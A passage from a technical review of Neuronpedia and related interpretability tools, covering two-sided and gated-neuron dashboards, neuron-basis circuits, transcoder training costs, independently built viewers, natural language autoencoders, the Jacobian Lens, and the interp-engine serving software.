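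No arrangement of highlighted tokens could have shown this, because it depended on a feature that another head had placed on an ordinary word. Typing in new sentences settled this case, but the released code leaves that function to whoever sets up a server.

### Units that use both signs

Most dashboards show only positive activations, which is enough for SAE and transcoder features because their activations are never negative. In OpenAI's weight-sparse transformer, a model trained on Python code with most of its weights held at zero, neurons and residual channels (the individual coordinates of the residual stream) can also take negative values, and these can have a different meaning from positive ones.

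Neuronpedia made a special page for this model, which Lin and colleagues announced in April 2026. The page shows the strongest positive and strongest negative examples side by side, and a language model labels each side separately. One neuron responds to the keyword *for* on the positive side and the built-in function *sorted* on the negative side. A standard page would have labeled it "for" and missed its response to *sorted*. A single label covering both sides would probably have been vague.

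The logit effects don't need to be recalculated for negative activations. If a neuron's output weights promote one token and suppress another, a negative activation does the reverse. The neuron above responds to *sorted* with a negative activation, so it promotes the tokens at the bottom of the list.

The usual dashboard text and labeling instructions also failed on this model. Ordinary Python files are full of comments, names and quoted text with words the model had never seen in training, and these produced top activations that made no sense. Neuronpedia's staff took an existing collection of Python code, removed or replaced the unfamiliar strings, and made the dashboards from the result. The usual instructions for the labeling model produced phrases like "snippets of code", which describe all of this model's input. Instructions written for Python produced more specific labels, such as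 "for loop and its iterable".

These changes make sense for a model that knows only simple Python, since text it can't process is little help in showing what it learned. Because of them, its pages can't be compared directly with any others on the site. Lin and colleagues warn that nobody has fully validated the work and advise caution in using it for research.

Because so few of the model's weights are nonzero, researchers can also study them one by one. Arnau Marin-Llobet and Stefan Heimersheim do this on a separate site called Weightpedia. They set a weight to zero, measure how much the model's predictions change on many texts, and show examples across several bands of effect size, from large to small. This adapts the older idea of range samples, using effect size instead of activation strength. They aim to understand a weight well enough to write a short program that predicts when it matters.

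### The return of ordinary neurons

Researchers had moved to SAE features largely because single neurons were hard to interpret. A second argument was that a circuit made of neurons would be far too large. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) disputes the second.

They tested Llama 3.1 8B on sentences where the verb has to agree with the subject, such as "The secretaries near the cars", which needs "have" and not "has". To test a circuit, they kept its units and replaced every other unit's activation with that unit's average. They then measured the gap *m* between the logits of the right and the wrong verb:

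$$\text{faithfulness} = \frac{m(\text{circuit}) - m(\text{nothing})}{m(\text{full model}) - m(\text{nothing})}$$

"Nothing" means that every unit has its average value. If the gap is 4 in the full model, 0 with nothing and 3.8 with the circuit, the faithfulness is 0.95. They also did the reverse, replacing the circuit and keeping the rest, where a good circuit leaves a score near 0. (They call this second score completeness. It isn't the completeness score on Neuronpedia's graph pages, where higher is better.)

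About 200 neurons were enough for nearly perfect scores on both. Earlier comparisons had used the coordinates of the MLP's output, each of which mixes contributions from many neurons. Arora and colleagues used the neurons' own activations instead, which made the circuits about 100 times smaller. They closed the rest of the gap to SAE features by switching to a better way of estimating each unit's importance, which treats the nonlinear steps as fixed multipliers and needs one backward pass instead of ten.

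A graph of neurons has no error nodes from an imperfect dictionary, since neurons are parts of the model. The method requires no training, so in principle it could cover the many models on Neuronpedia that lack a transcoder for every layer. It shares the older graphs' problem with attention because it also freezes the attention weights. The result concerns the size of a circuit and doesn't measure how readable its parts are. Arora and colleagues did find small groups of neurons that map a city to its state, and they could use these groups to change the answer, but a graph of 200 neurons is only useful if a reader can tell what each neuron is doing.

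This brings back the neuron page and its old difficulties, along with a new one. Llama, Gemma and most other recent models use gated neurons, which take two weighted sums of the residual stream, called "gate" and "in", and multiply one by a function of the other. In Llama's version, the activation is

$$\text{swish}(g) \times u, \qquad \text{swish}(g) = \frac{g}{1 + e^{-g}}$$

where *g* is the gate value and *u* the in value. Swish leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged and turns negative ones into small negative ones, never below about −0.28. Either input can have either sign:

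| Gate | In | Activation |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 5.72 |
| 3 | −2 | −5.72 |
| −1 | 2 | −0.54 |
| −1 | −2 | 0.54 |

The neuron's activation is positive in both the first and last rows, but under opposite conditions. The last row's values are also too small to appear in a list of top examples, so even a two-sided page like the one for OpenAI's model would not show them.

*GLUScope* (Gerstner and Schütze, 2026) shows that this happens in practice. The tool ran the open model OLMo-7B over 45,734 texts, and its pages show how often each of the four combinations occurs, with 16 examples for each measured quantity. One neuron in the last layer has output weights that promote the word "again". Its strongest positive activations are on "door" and on the end of "volcanoes", with no apparent pattern. A pattern appears only when gate and in are both negative. In that case, the neuron often fires on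 words like "once", where "again" is already a likely next word, and makes "again" more likely. A standard page would have listed "again" in the logit effects, but the top texts would have seemed to contradict it.

Gerstner and Schütze also wrote in February 2026 that Neuronpedia wasn't directly designed for exploring neurons. On November 9, Neuronpedia released pages for 8.6 million neurons, with community explanations for at most 15% of them.

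Logit effects follow from a neuron's output weights just as they do for a feature, and a neuron's address is more durable because it stays valid as long as the model exists, with no dictionary to retrain. The panels that rely on sparsity work less well for neurons. According to its Neuronpedia page, one transcoder feature for Qwen3-4B fires on 0.006% of the 2.1 million tokens in its sample, or about 126 tokens, few enough for someone to read every example. A gated neuron has a nonzero value on nearly all 2.1 million, so the share of tokens where it is nonzero is uninformative, and its top 20 texts show a tiny part of its activity. The main evidence becomes samples from the rest of its range, taken for each combination of signs.

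Arora and colleagues partly addressed this in ADAG, their system for labeling graphs, by collecting a neuron's top texts for both positive and negative activations. The same need arises for *ICA Lens*, which Neuronpedia released together with the neurons, because the directions it finds in a model's activations also have two signs. It finds them with a statistical method, without training a dictionary.

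## What shared hosting saved, and why some groups built their own interface

Neuronpedia has added pages for attention heads and neurons, yet Dumas, Gerstner and Schütze, and the makers of Weightpedia all built separate tools. How much a group saves by using a shared site depends on which part of the work is expensive for that group. Taking up a new method has roughly five costs:

| Cost | What a shared host removes | What remains |
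|---|---|---|
| Training the features | Nothing directly | All of it, unless someone has published the weights |
| Computing activations and labels | Nearly all of it, for features already on the site | Checking the labels, and making dashboards for new features |
| Building an interface | The standard panels, links and steering controls | Anything the standard page can't show |
| Running the model | GPUs and the software to serve them | Limits on models, prompt length and requests |
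| Learning to read the results | Some of it, through public examples | The hours that each graph takes |

### Training the features

Ameisen and colleagues estimated how long it would take to train CLTs for two of Google's open models on a single H100, an Nvidia data-center GPU. A CLT for Gemma 2 2B with 2 million features, trained on 1 billion tokens, would take about 210 hours. One for Gemma 2 9B with 5 million features, trained on 3 billion tokens, would take about 3,844 hours, or 20 days on a server with eight H100s.

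A rough count reproduces both estimates:

$$\text{operations} \approx 6 \times \text{tokens} \times \text{features} \times \text{width} \times \left(1 + \frac{L}{2}\right)$$

The width is the length of a residual-stream vector, and *L* is the number of layers. Each feature has one encoder vector and, on average, about *L*/2 decoder vectors. Training takes about six operations per token for each number in these vectors. For Gemma 2 2B, with a width of 2,304 and 26 layers, this gives 3.9 × 10²⁰ operations, compared with Ameisen and colleagues' figure of 3.8 × 10²⁰. The 9B model is about four times as large, but training its CLT takes 18 times as many operations, because features, tokens, width and layers all increase and the formula multiplies them.

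These estimates assume that the GPUs reach half their theoretical speed, which a university group may not manage. In *CLT-Forge*, Draye, Palit and colleagues (2026) describe an open library for training CLTs and reading the results. They trained a CLT with about a million features for Llama 3.2 1B, a small Meta model, on 300 million tokens. This took 17 hours on eight H100s, or 136 GPU-hours. By the formula above, one pass over that text at half the theoretical speed should take about 19 GPU-hours.

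Storage is another problem, because a transcoder's training data are the model's own activations. Saving them for 1 billion tokens from every layer of Llama 3.2 1B takes over 130 terabytes, according to *The Circuit Analysis Research Landscape*, the August 2025 joint post by Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues. Most researchers keep a small buffer of activations and refill it as they go, which makes it harder to shuffle the tokens thoroughly. Ameisen and colleagues had found that skipping the shuffling made results significantly worse, but the joint post reports little effect on the final result. Draye and colleagues instead stored the activations, compressing them from about 20 terabytes to about 4.

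Neuronpedia doesn't do any of this work for its users. Lin writes that the site added Qwen3-4B in August 2025 because transcoders from the Anthropic Fellows had become available.

### Computing activations and labels

The best figures for how long dashboards take to build come from a group that couldn't use hosted ones. In *Circuit Tracing in Vision–Language Models*, Yang, Xiong and colleagues (2026) traced how the 4-billion-parameter chat version of Gemma 3 answers questions about images. Computing one attribution graph took 20 minutes on an H100, and finding the top examples for the graph's roughly 1,000 features took 20 hours.

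Neuronpedia's staff do the second job in advance, so a visitor gets a graph in seconds, with a dashboard for every feature. The ratio of 60 probably overstates the saving for text, because Yang and colleagues searched 28,000 images and about 20 million tokens of text, while the pages for GPT-2 small draw on 3.1 million tokens. Precomputing also means processing millions of features that nobody will ever open, which Yang and colleagues avoided. It makes more sense for a model that many people study than for one that a single group studies once.

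Several outside papers have used Neuronpedia's stored data. *SAGE* (2025), which presents a multi-step system for explaining SAE features, takes its top examples from the site's dashboards and its activation values from the API. Its baseline is Neuronpedia's labeling method, and GPT-5 writes the explanations for both. *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (2026), an audit of how researchers score labels, used the API to get labels and 25 text snippets for each of 500 random features of GPT-2 small. Shared hosting probably saved Birardi the most work. His paper, *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025), uses the site's graphs and its measurements of features on new sentences, and notes that Neuronpedia can display the resulting supernodes, so he didn't need to train transcoders, compute dashboards or write a viewer.

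A group that computes its own dashboards knows which settings it used, but researchers who take data from a host depend on the host's documentation, which can be incomplete. *Circuit Insights* (2025) compares its feature descriptions with Neuronpedia's labels, but notes that the exact procedure behind those labels "is not documented in detail". In the audit of scoring, the version of the code behind Neuronpedia's stored results had to be inferred because the site's list of dependencies didn't specify one. The relevant files had not changed in a way that mattered since November 2024, so the inference is probably right.

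### Running models and learning to read graphs

Shared hosting saves the most on large models. At 16 bits per parameter, a model with 70 billion parameters takes up about 140 gigabytes, but an H100 GPU usually has only 80 gigabytes of memory. Neuronpedia lets anyone query a model of this size, Llama 3.3 70B, through a browser. According to Lin and Chanin, Neuronpedia was running more than 20 models live in June 2026.

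Visitors share these machines, so the site limits how much each can use. One of its newer services translates activations into English. Each user can send it 120 requests an hour, and each request covers up to 16 tokens. A 1,000-token text needs 63 requests, about half the hourly allowance. This limit is enough for reading a few examples but slow for an experiment on thousands of texts. Researchers running one have to ask for a higher limit or use their own GPUs.

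Shared hosting can do less to reduce the time it takes to understand a graph. People who learn the interface on one model can use it on the next, and they can study graphs that others have annotated. The August 2025 release also included a two-part video course, *Attribution Graphs for Dummies*, by researchers from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Goodfire. But the course helps users of any interface, and it doesn't reduce the number of nodes they have to interpret. Yang and colleagues relied on human experts to group the features in their graphs, and they name the effort this took as one of their method's main limitations.

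### How quickly methods reached the site

If hosting makes methods cheaper to adopt, a short wait between publication and a hosted version is useful:

| Method | Published | On Neuronpedia | Wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attribution graphs | March 27, 2025 | May 29, 2025 | 9 weeks |
| Explanations of attention in graphs | July 2025 | April 2026, by a different method | 9 months |
| Gemma Scope 2 | December 19, 2025 | Some dashboards still missing on January 28, 2026 | Over 40 days |
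| HeadVis | May 4, 2026 | June 9, 2026 | 5 weeks |

The shortest waits were for methods from Anthropic, which worked with Neuronpedia on the hosted versions. Lin writes that Anthropic's researchers also spent significant time helping other organizations understand and implement attribution graphs. A group without such a partner might wait much longer.

The dates also don't show how long adoption would have taken without the site. By August 2025, EleutherAI had published its own library for attribution graphs and Goodfire had built one for internal use. Organizations with experienced engineers could evidently reproduce the method within about four months. Neuronpedia made more difference to people who would never have written such a library, but nobody knows how many of them used the site for research.

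### The collaboration of August 2025

Lin says open-source collaboration avoided duplicate effort when four teams tested eleven types of transcoder for the joint post. This is plausible, especially since the post includes negative results, and other groups can skip those experiments.

For example, the teams fine-tuned a full set of transcoders so that GPT-2 would give nearly the same predictions with them in place of its MLPs. The gap between the two sets of predictions fell from 0.33 to 0.20. But the replacement score, the share of influence on the output that traces back to input tokens rather than errors, got slightly worse, falling from 0.723 to 0.705. Adding a direct linear path to per-layer transcoders similarly reduced the reconstruction error on GPT-2 without improving the replacement score, although it gave some advantage on Llama 3.2 1B.

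Other findings reduce the compute needed for training. Only a few features are active on any token, so software can skip the multiplications for the others. In one test of five programs that do this, the slowest took 8.35 seconds for a step that the fastest finished in 0.84. Lindsey and colleagues also recommend training transcoders with 5 to 10 times as many active features as a reader wants to see, then pruning the rest. This gave better graphs than training for the final number directly.

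These savings came from dividing the work, publishing the results and releasing the code, none of which required a website with dashboards. Hosting probably helped the teams coordinate, since Neuronpedia's staff took part as researchers and the site published the post and displayed some of the graphs. But the post is better evidence for the benefits of open collaboration in general than for those of shared hosting.

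### Methods that are not feature dictionaries

Two methods that Neuronpedia added in 2026 have no features. *Natural Language Autoencoders* (Lin and Chanin, 2026) describes one of them, the natural language autoencoder (NLA), which is a pair of language models. The first model turns an activation vector into English text, and the second tries to rebuild the vector from that text. If the rebuilt vector is close to the original, the text has probably kept much of the vector's information. The text can still contain false statements, and Lin and Chanin warn that NLAs sometimes confabulate.

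The other is the Jacobian Lens. For each layer of a model, researchers fit a mapping from activations to words. They use it to list concepts the model seems to be working with but hasn't written. *Welcome to the J-Space* (Lin and Chanin, 2026) gives the example of asking Qwen how many legs the animal that spins webs has. Qwen answers correctly without writing out any reasoning, and the top word in the lens is "spiders".

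With either method, the reader starts with one activation vector from one prompt. Most of the standard dashboard doesn't apply, because there is no fixed unit to collect top activations for. The closest equivalent is the logit-effects panel, which resembles the lens's word list. *A review of Anthropic's global workspace paper* calls the lens "a straightforward upgrade to the logit lens", an older method that applies the calculation behind logit effects to the whole residual stream.

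Both methods still reused a good deal of the site, as did HeadVis:

| Method | What it reused | What it needed |
|---|---|---|
| HeadVis | Address scheme, menus, embedding in other pages, downloads | A page for each attention head |
| NLAs | Live models, API, outside contributions, SAE feature pages | A chat in which users pick a token to explain |
| Jacobian Lens | Live models, address scheme, outside contributions | Word lists, and controls for swapping one concept for another |

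Most of what carried over is infrastructure: a place to run the model, a stable link for each result and a way for outsiders to add to the collection. This infrastructure also helped the site expand quickly. The lens launched with two models on Monday, July 6, 2026, and had 12 by Friday. The staff had fitted lenses for 36 models by then, so running the models may have limited the expansion more than fitting the lenses did.

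Neuronpedia's staff also tried using NLAs to label SAE features on the older dashboards. They passed a feature's vector to the first model of an NLA, as if it were an activation, and sometimes got a reasonable label. They also added three ways of scoring existing labels with an NLA. One turns the label into a vector and compares it with the feature's vector, but it almost always gave very bad scores. The other two compare the label's wording with the NLA's description, which works better. Lin and Chanin say they don't know why any of this works and call their tests "super unscientific", so at most these methods are an easy way to get a second opinion on a label.

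A host can also maintain a tool when its inventors don't. Anthropic published the code for HeadVis as a reference implementation, and Luger and colleagues state in the repository that they don't maintain it or accept contributions. Neuronpedia's staff added a box for testing heads on new text and corrected the layer numbers for recent Qwen models a month after releasing their version.

### CLT-Forge and the vision-language study

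Draye and colleagues are the clearest example of a group that knew the shared interface but chose not to use it. They computed and pruned their graphs with circuit-tracer, the library behind Neuronpedia's graphs, then wrote a new viewer with Dash, a Python tool for building web applications. The viewer shows each feature's top tokens and texts and an automated label, and users can group features, connect the groups and change their activations, much as on Neuronpedia.

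Draye and colleagues call Neuronpedia's interfaces very useful but say they "remain difficult to extend and integrate into research workflows". They also complain that researchers have to combine separate tools for training, labeling, graphs and display. They wanted a simpler alternative that academic groups could modify quickly. Their library makes a single pass over about 10 million tokens to collect every feature's top texts and prepare the instructions a language model uses to write labels, and it stores the results in one database.

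Neuronpedia's code had been open for a year by then, so freedom to modify the site evidently wasn't enough, as Lin had feared when he released the code. But Draye and colleagues don't give an example of a change that proved difficult, and they didn't test whether people work faster with their interface. They evaluated how well the CLTs imitate the models and how efficiently the library trains them.

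Yang and colleagues had a different problem because their model takes images. They trained a transcoder for each of its 34 layers on text and images together. Training took about 60 hours on eight H100s, or 480 GPU-hours. Google DeepMind had released transcoders for the same model two months before Yang and colleagues published their paper, probably too late for them to use.

They might have trained their own transcoders anyway. Their transcoders left less variance unexplained when trained on text and images than when trained on text alone, especially in the middle layers. But they measured each version on its own kind of data, so the result doesn't show how well text-only transcoders would handle images.

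The dashboard also had to change. In text, a highlighted word shows the reader what a feature responded to. Gemma 3 compresses an image into 256 tokens that mean nothing to a reader, so Yang and colleagues computed maps of the regions that the model's image encoder attends to. The maps take up about 2 terabytes and are often hard to read. To understand features in a graph for a picture of a sea otter, the team added 30 more otter pictures to the search, which made the features much easier to interpret. A precomputed dashboard doesn't allow this because its examples are fixed before anyone knows which prompt matters. However, a feature for animals in water may look like an otter feature if most of its examples are otters.

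Yang and colleagues still saved a lot of work by building on shared software. They extended circuit-tracer so that image tokens could influence one another in both directions, and built their activation analysis on SAEDashboard. They computed dashboards only for features in the graphs they wanted to read, usually fewer than 2,000, citing the resources needed to compute and store the rest.

Two other groups built their own interfaces because they had different questions. *ConceptTracer* (2026) examines how well individual neurons match concepts that researchers defined in advance, and describes Neuronpedia as centered on SAE features and on concepts found without such definitions. Neuronpedia's November 2026 neuron pages do cover individual neurons, but they don't start from a list of known concepts.

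*Exploring Text Classification Models with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) presents SAEfarer, a tool that runs inside a programming notebook and connects features with a classifier's mistakes. Its overview page has a table showing which categories the classifier confuses. Its activation rate is the share of texts a feature fires on, whereas a standard dashboard uses the share of tokens. If a feature fires on one token in each of 50 texts, out of 100 texts with 100 tokens each, the rate is 50% in SAEfarer and 0.5% on a standard dashboard. The text-based rate is usually more useful to someone sorting texts into categories.

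### Open code, open weights and coding agents

Some of the savings that people associate with Neuronpedia come from open code and would exist without the site. CLT-Forge and the vision-language study both used circuit-tracer on the groups' own machines. The open code saved both groups from having to write the graph algorithm, but they saved no work by way of the site.

Open weights can also spare people the training, even without a hosted interface. The staff's lenses can be downloaded as *Jacobian Lens*, and Anthropic's library includes a viewer that runs locally. The independent *Jacobian Lens Playground* uses the same lenses in its own interface. According to its instructions, about 100 prompts are enough to fit a useful first lens, compared with 1,000 for the released ones, so even training may take little compute for this method. Sharing can also prevent duplicate work. The review of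 the paper behind the lens mentions a plan to train lenses for several models and a hope that some would appear on Neuronpedia, followed by a note that the site "already did this".

Coding agents, which are AI systems that write and test software, affect the cost of the interface most. In April 2026, Lin and colleagues wrote that building an interpretability tool is "often a matter of a few dollars and a well-crafted prompt". They now think finding useful tools is harder because the tools are scattered, and they launched a public directory of them. If they are right, a ready-made interface was worth more in 2024 than it is now.

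This might explain why several groups built their own viewers in 2026, but there is little evidence for it. Dumas had already built one in 2024, and Draye and colleagues don't mention coding agents among their reasons. An agent can write a dashboard in an afternoon, but someone still has to pay for the 20 GPU-hours needed to generate its data. Stored activations and running models are therefore likely to stay valuable longer than the interface.

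No one has measured how long a group takes to adopt a method with and without a shared host. The closest evidence is Patel and colleagues' switch from transcoder features to neurons, which shows which steps the site had spared them but not how many hours those steps took. The joint post suggests a better experiment, in which researchers would time how long it takes to get from an unexpected behavior to a correct, tested explanation with different tools.

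### Whether hosting decides which models people study

Researchers may study the models a popular host offers and neglect others, and there are signs of this. Birardi worked on Gemma 2 2B, the first model for which Neuronpedia offered new graphs, and so did Patel and colleagues. The 2026 audit of label scores used the same model and GPT-2 small, which dates from 2019.

But groups that worked outside the site made similar choices. Draye and colleagues trained CLTs for GPT-2 and Llama 3.2 1B, and Yang and colleagues chose a model with 4 billion parameters. Training transcoders takes less compute for small models, and older models have earlier results to compare with. The history of Qwen3-4B on Neuronpedia also suggests that hosting follows the release of weights. Hosting probably strengthens a preference that would exist anyway, but nobody has separated the two effects.

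Neuronpedia's staff try to follow demand. In June 2026 they polled readers on which models to add, and they accept SAEs, transcoders, NLAs and lenses from outsiders. But a poll of existing users is unlikely to reach people who left because the site didn't have their model. Contributors also need GPUs, which favors models that a well-funded group has already decided to study. There are exceptions, such as a volunteer who trained NLAs for a small Gemma 4 model on a consumer GPU with 4 gigabytes of memory.

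### A small team, a single site and interp-engine

The other common objection is that everyone has to wait for a few people. The delay with the Gemma Scope 2 dashboards supports this. Neuronpedia's staff also went three months without a blog post before November 2025, when they admitted in a post's subtitle that they "waited too long". The staff also depend on outside software. In January 2026, Chanin and colleagues wrote that several of the site's models, including Gemma 3 and Llama 3.3 70B, ran on NNsight, a library from another research group.

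On August 31, 2026, Lin released interp-engine, which now runs all of the site's live tools. Researchers can also install it themselves and use it to read or change activations at 34 standard points in a model. These points have the same names in every architecture, so researchers don't have to rewrite an experiment for each new model. A companion tool estimates which GPU a model needs, including private ones.

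The engine builds on vLLM, software for serving language models to many users at once. Lin reports over 40 times the throughput of Hugging Face's Transformers library on DeepSeek-V4-Flash, a large open model. In a demonstration with the Jacobian Lens, one generation finished about 7 times faster with the same output. These are his own measurements, and Transformers isn't designed for serving many users, so the comparison favors the engine. He also checked the engine's outputs against other tools on more than 50 models and found several errors in the other tools.

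The code and data that Lin published in March 2025 already let groups run their own copy of the site, but the biggest gap was a fast way to run models, which interp-engine now provides. The site, the engine and the stored dashboards are all free, though a group still has to pay for GPUs and find someone to keep everything working. Self-hosting therefore suits a laboratory that has engineers or a model it can't share, but not a student with a laptop.

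If Neuronpedia closed, another group could restore most of its pages, because the staff publish top activations, labels and other data for download. But papers, graph files and other tools refer to features by their addresses on the original site. Unless the new host took over those addresses, readers of older papers would have to look up each feature again by its model, source set and number.
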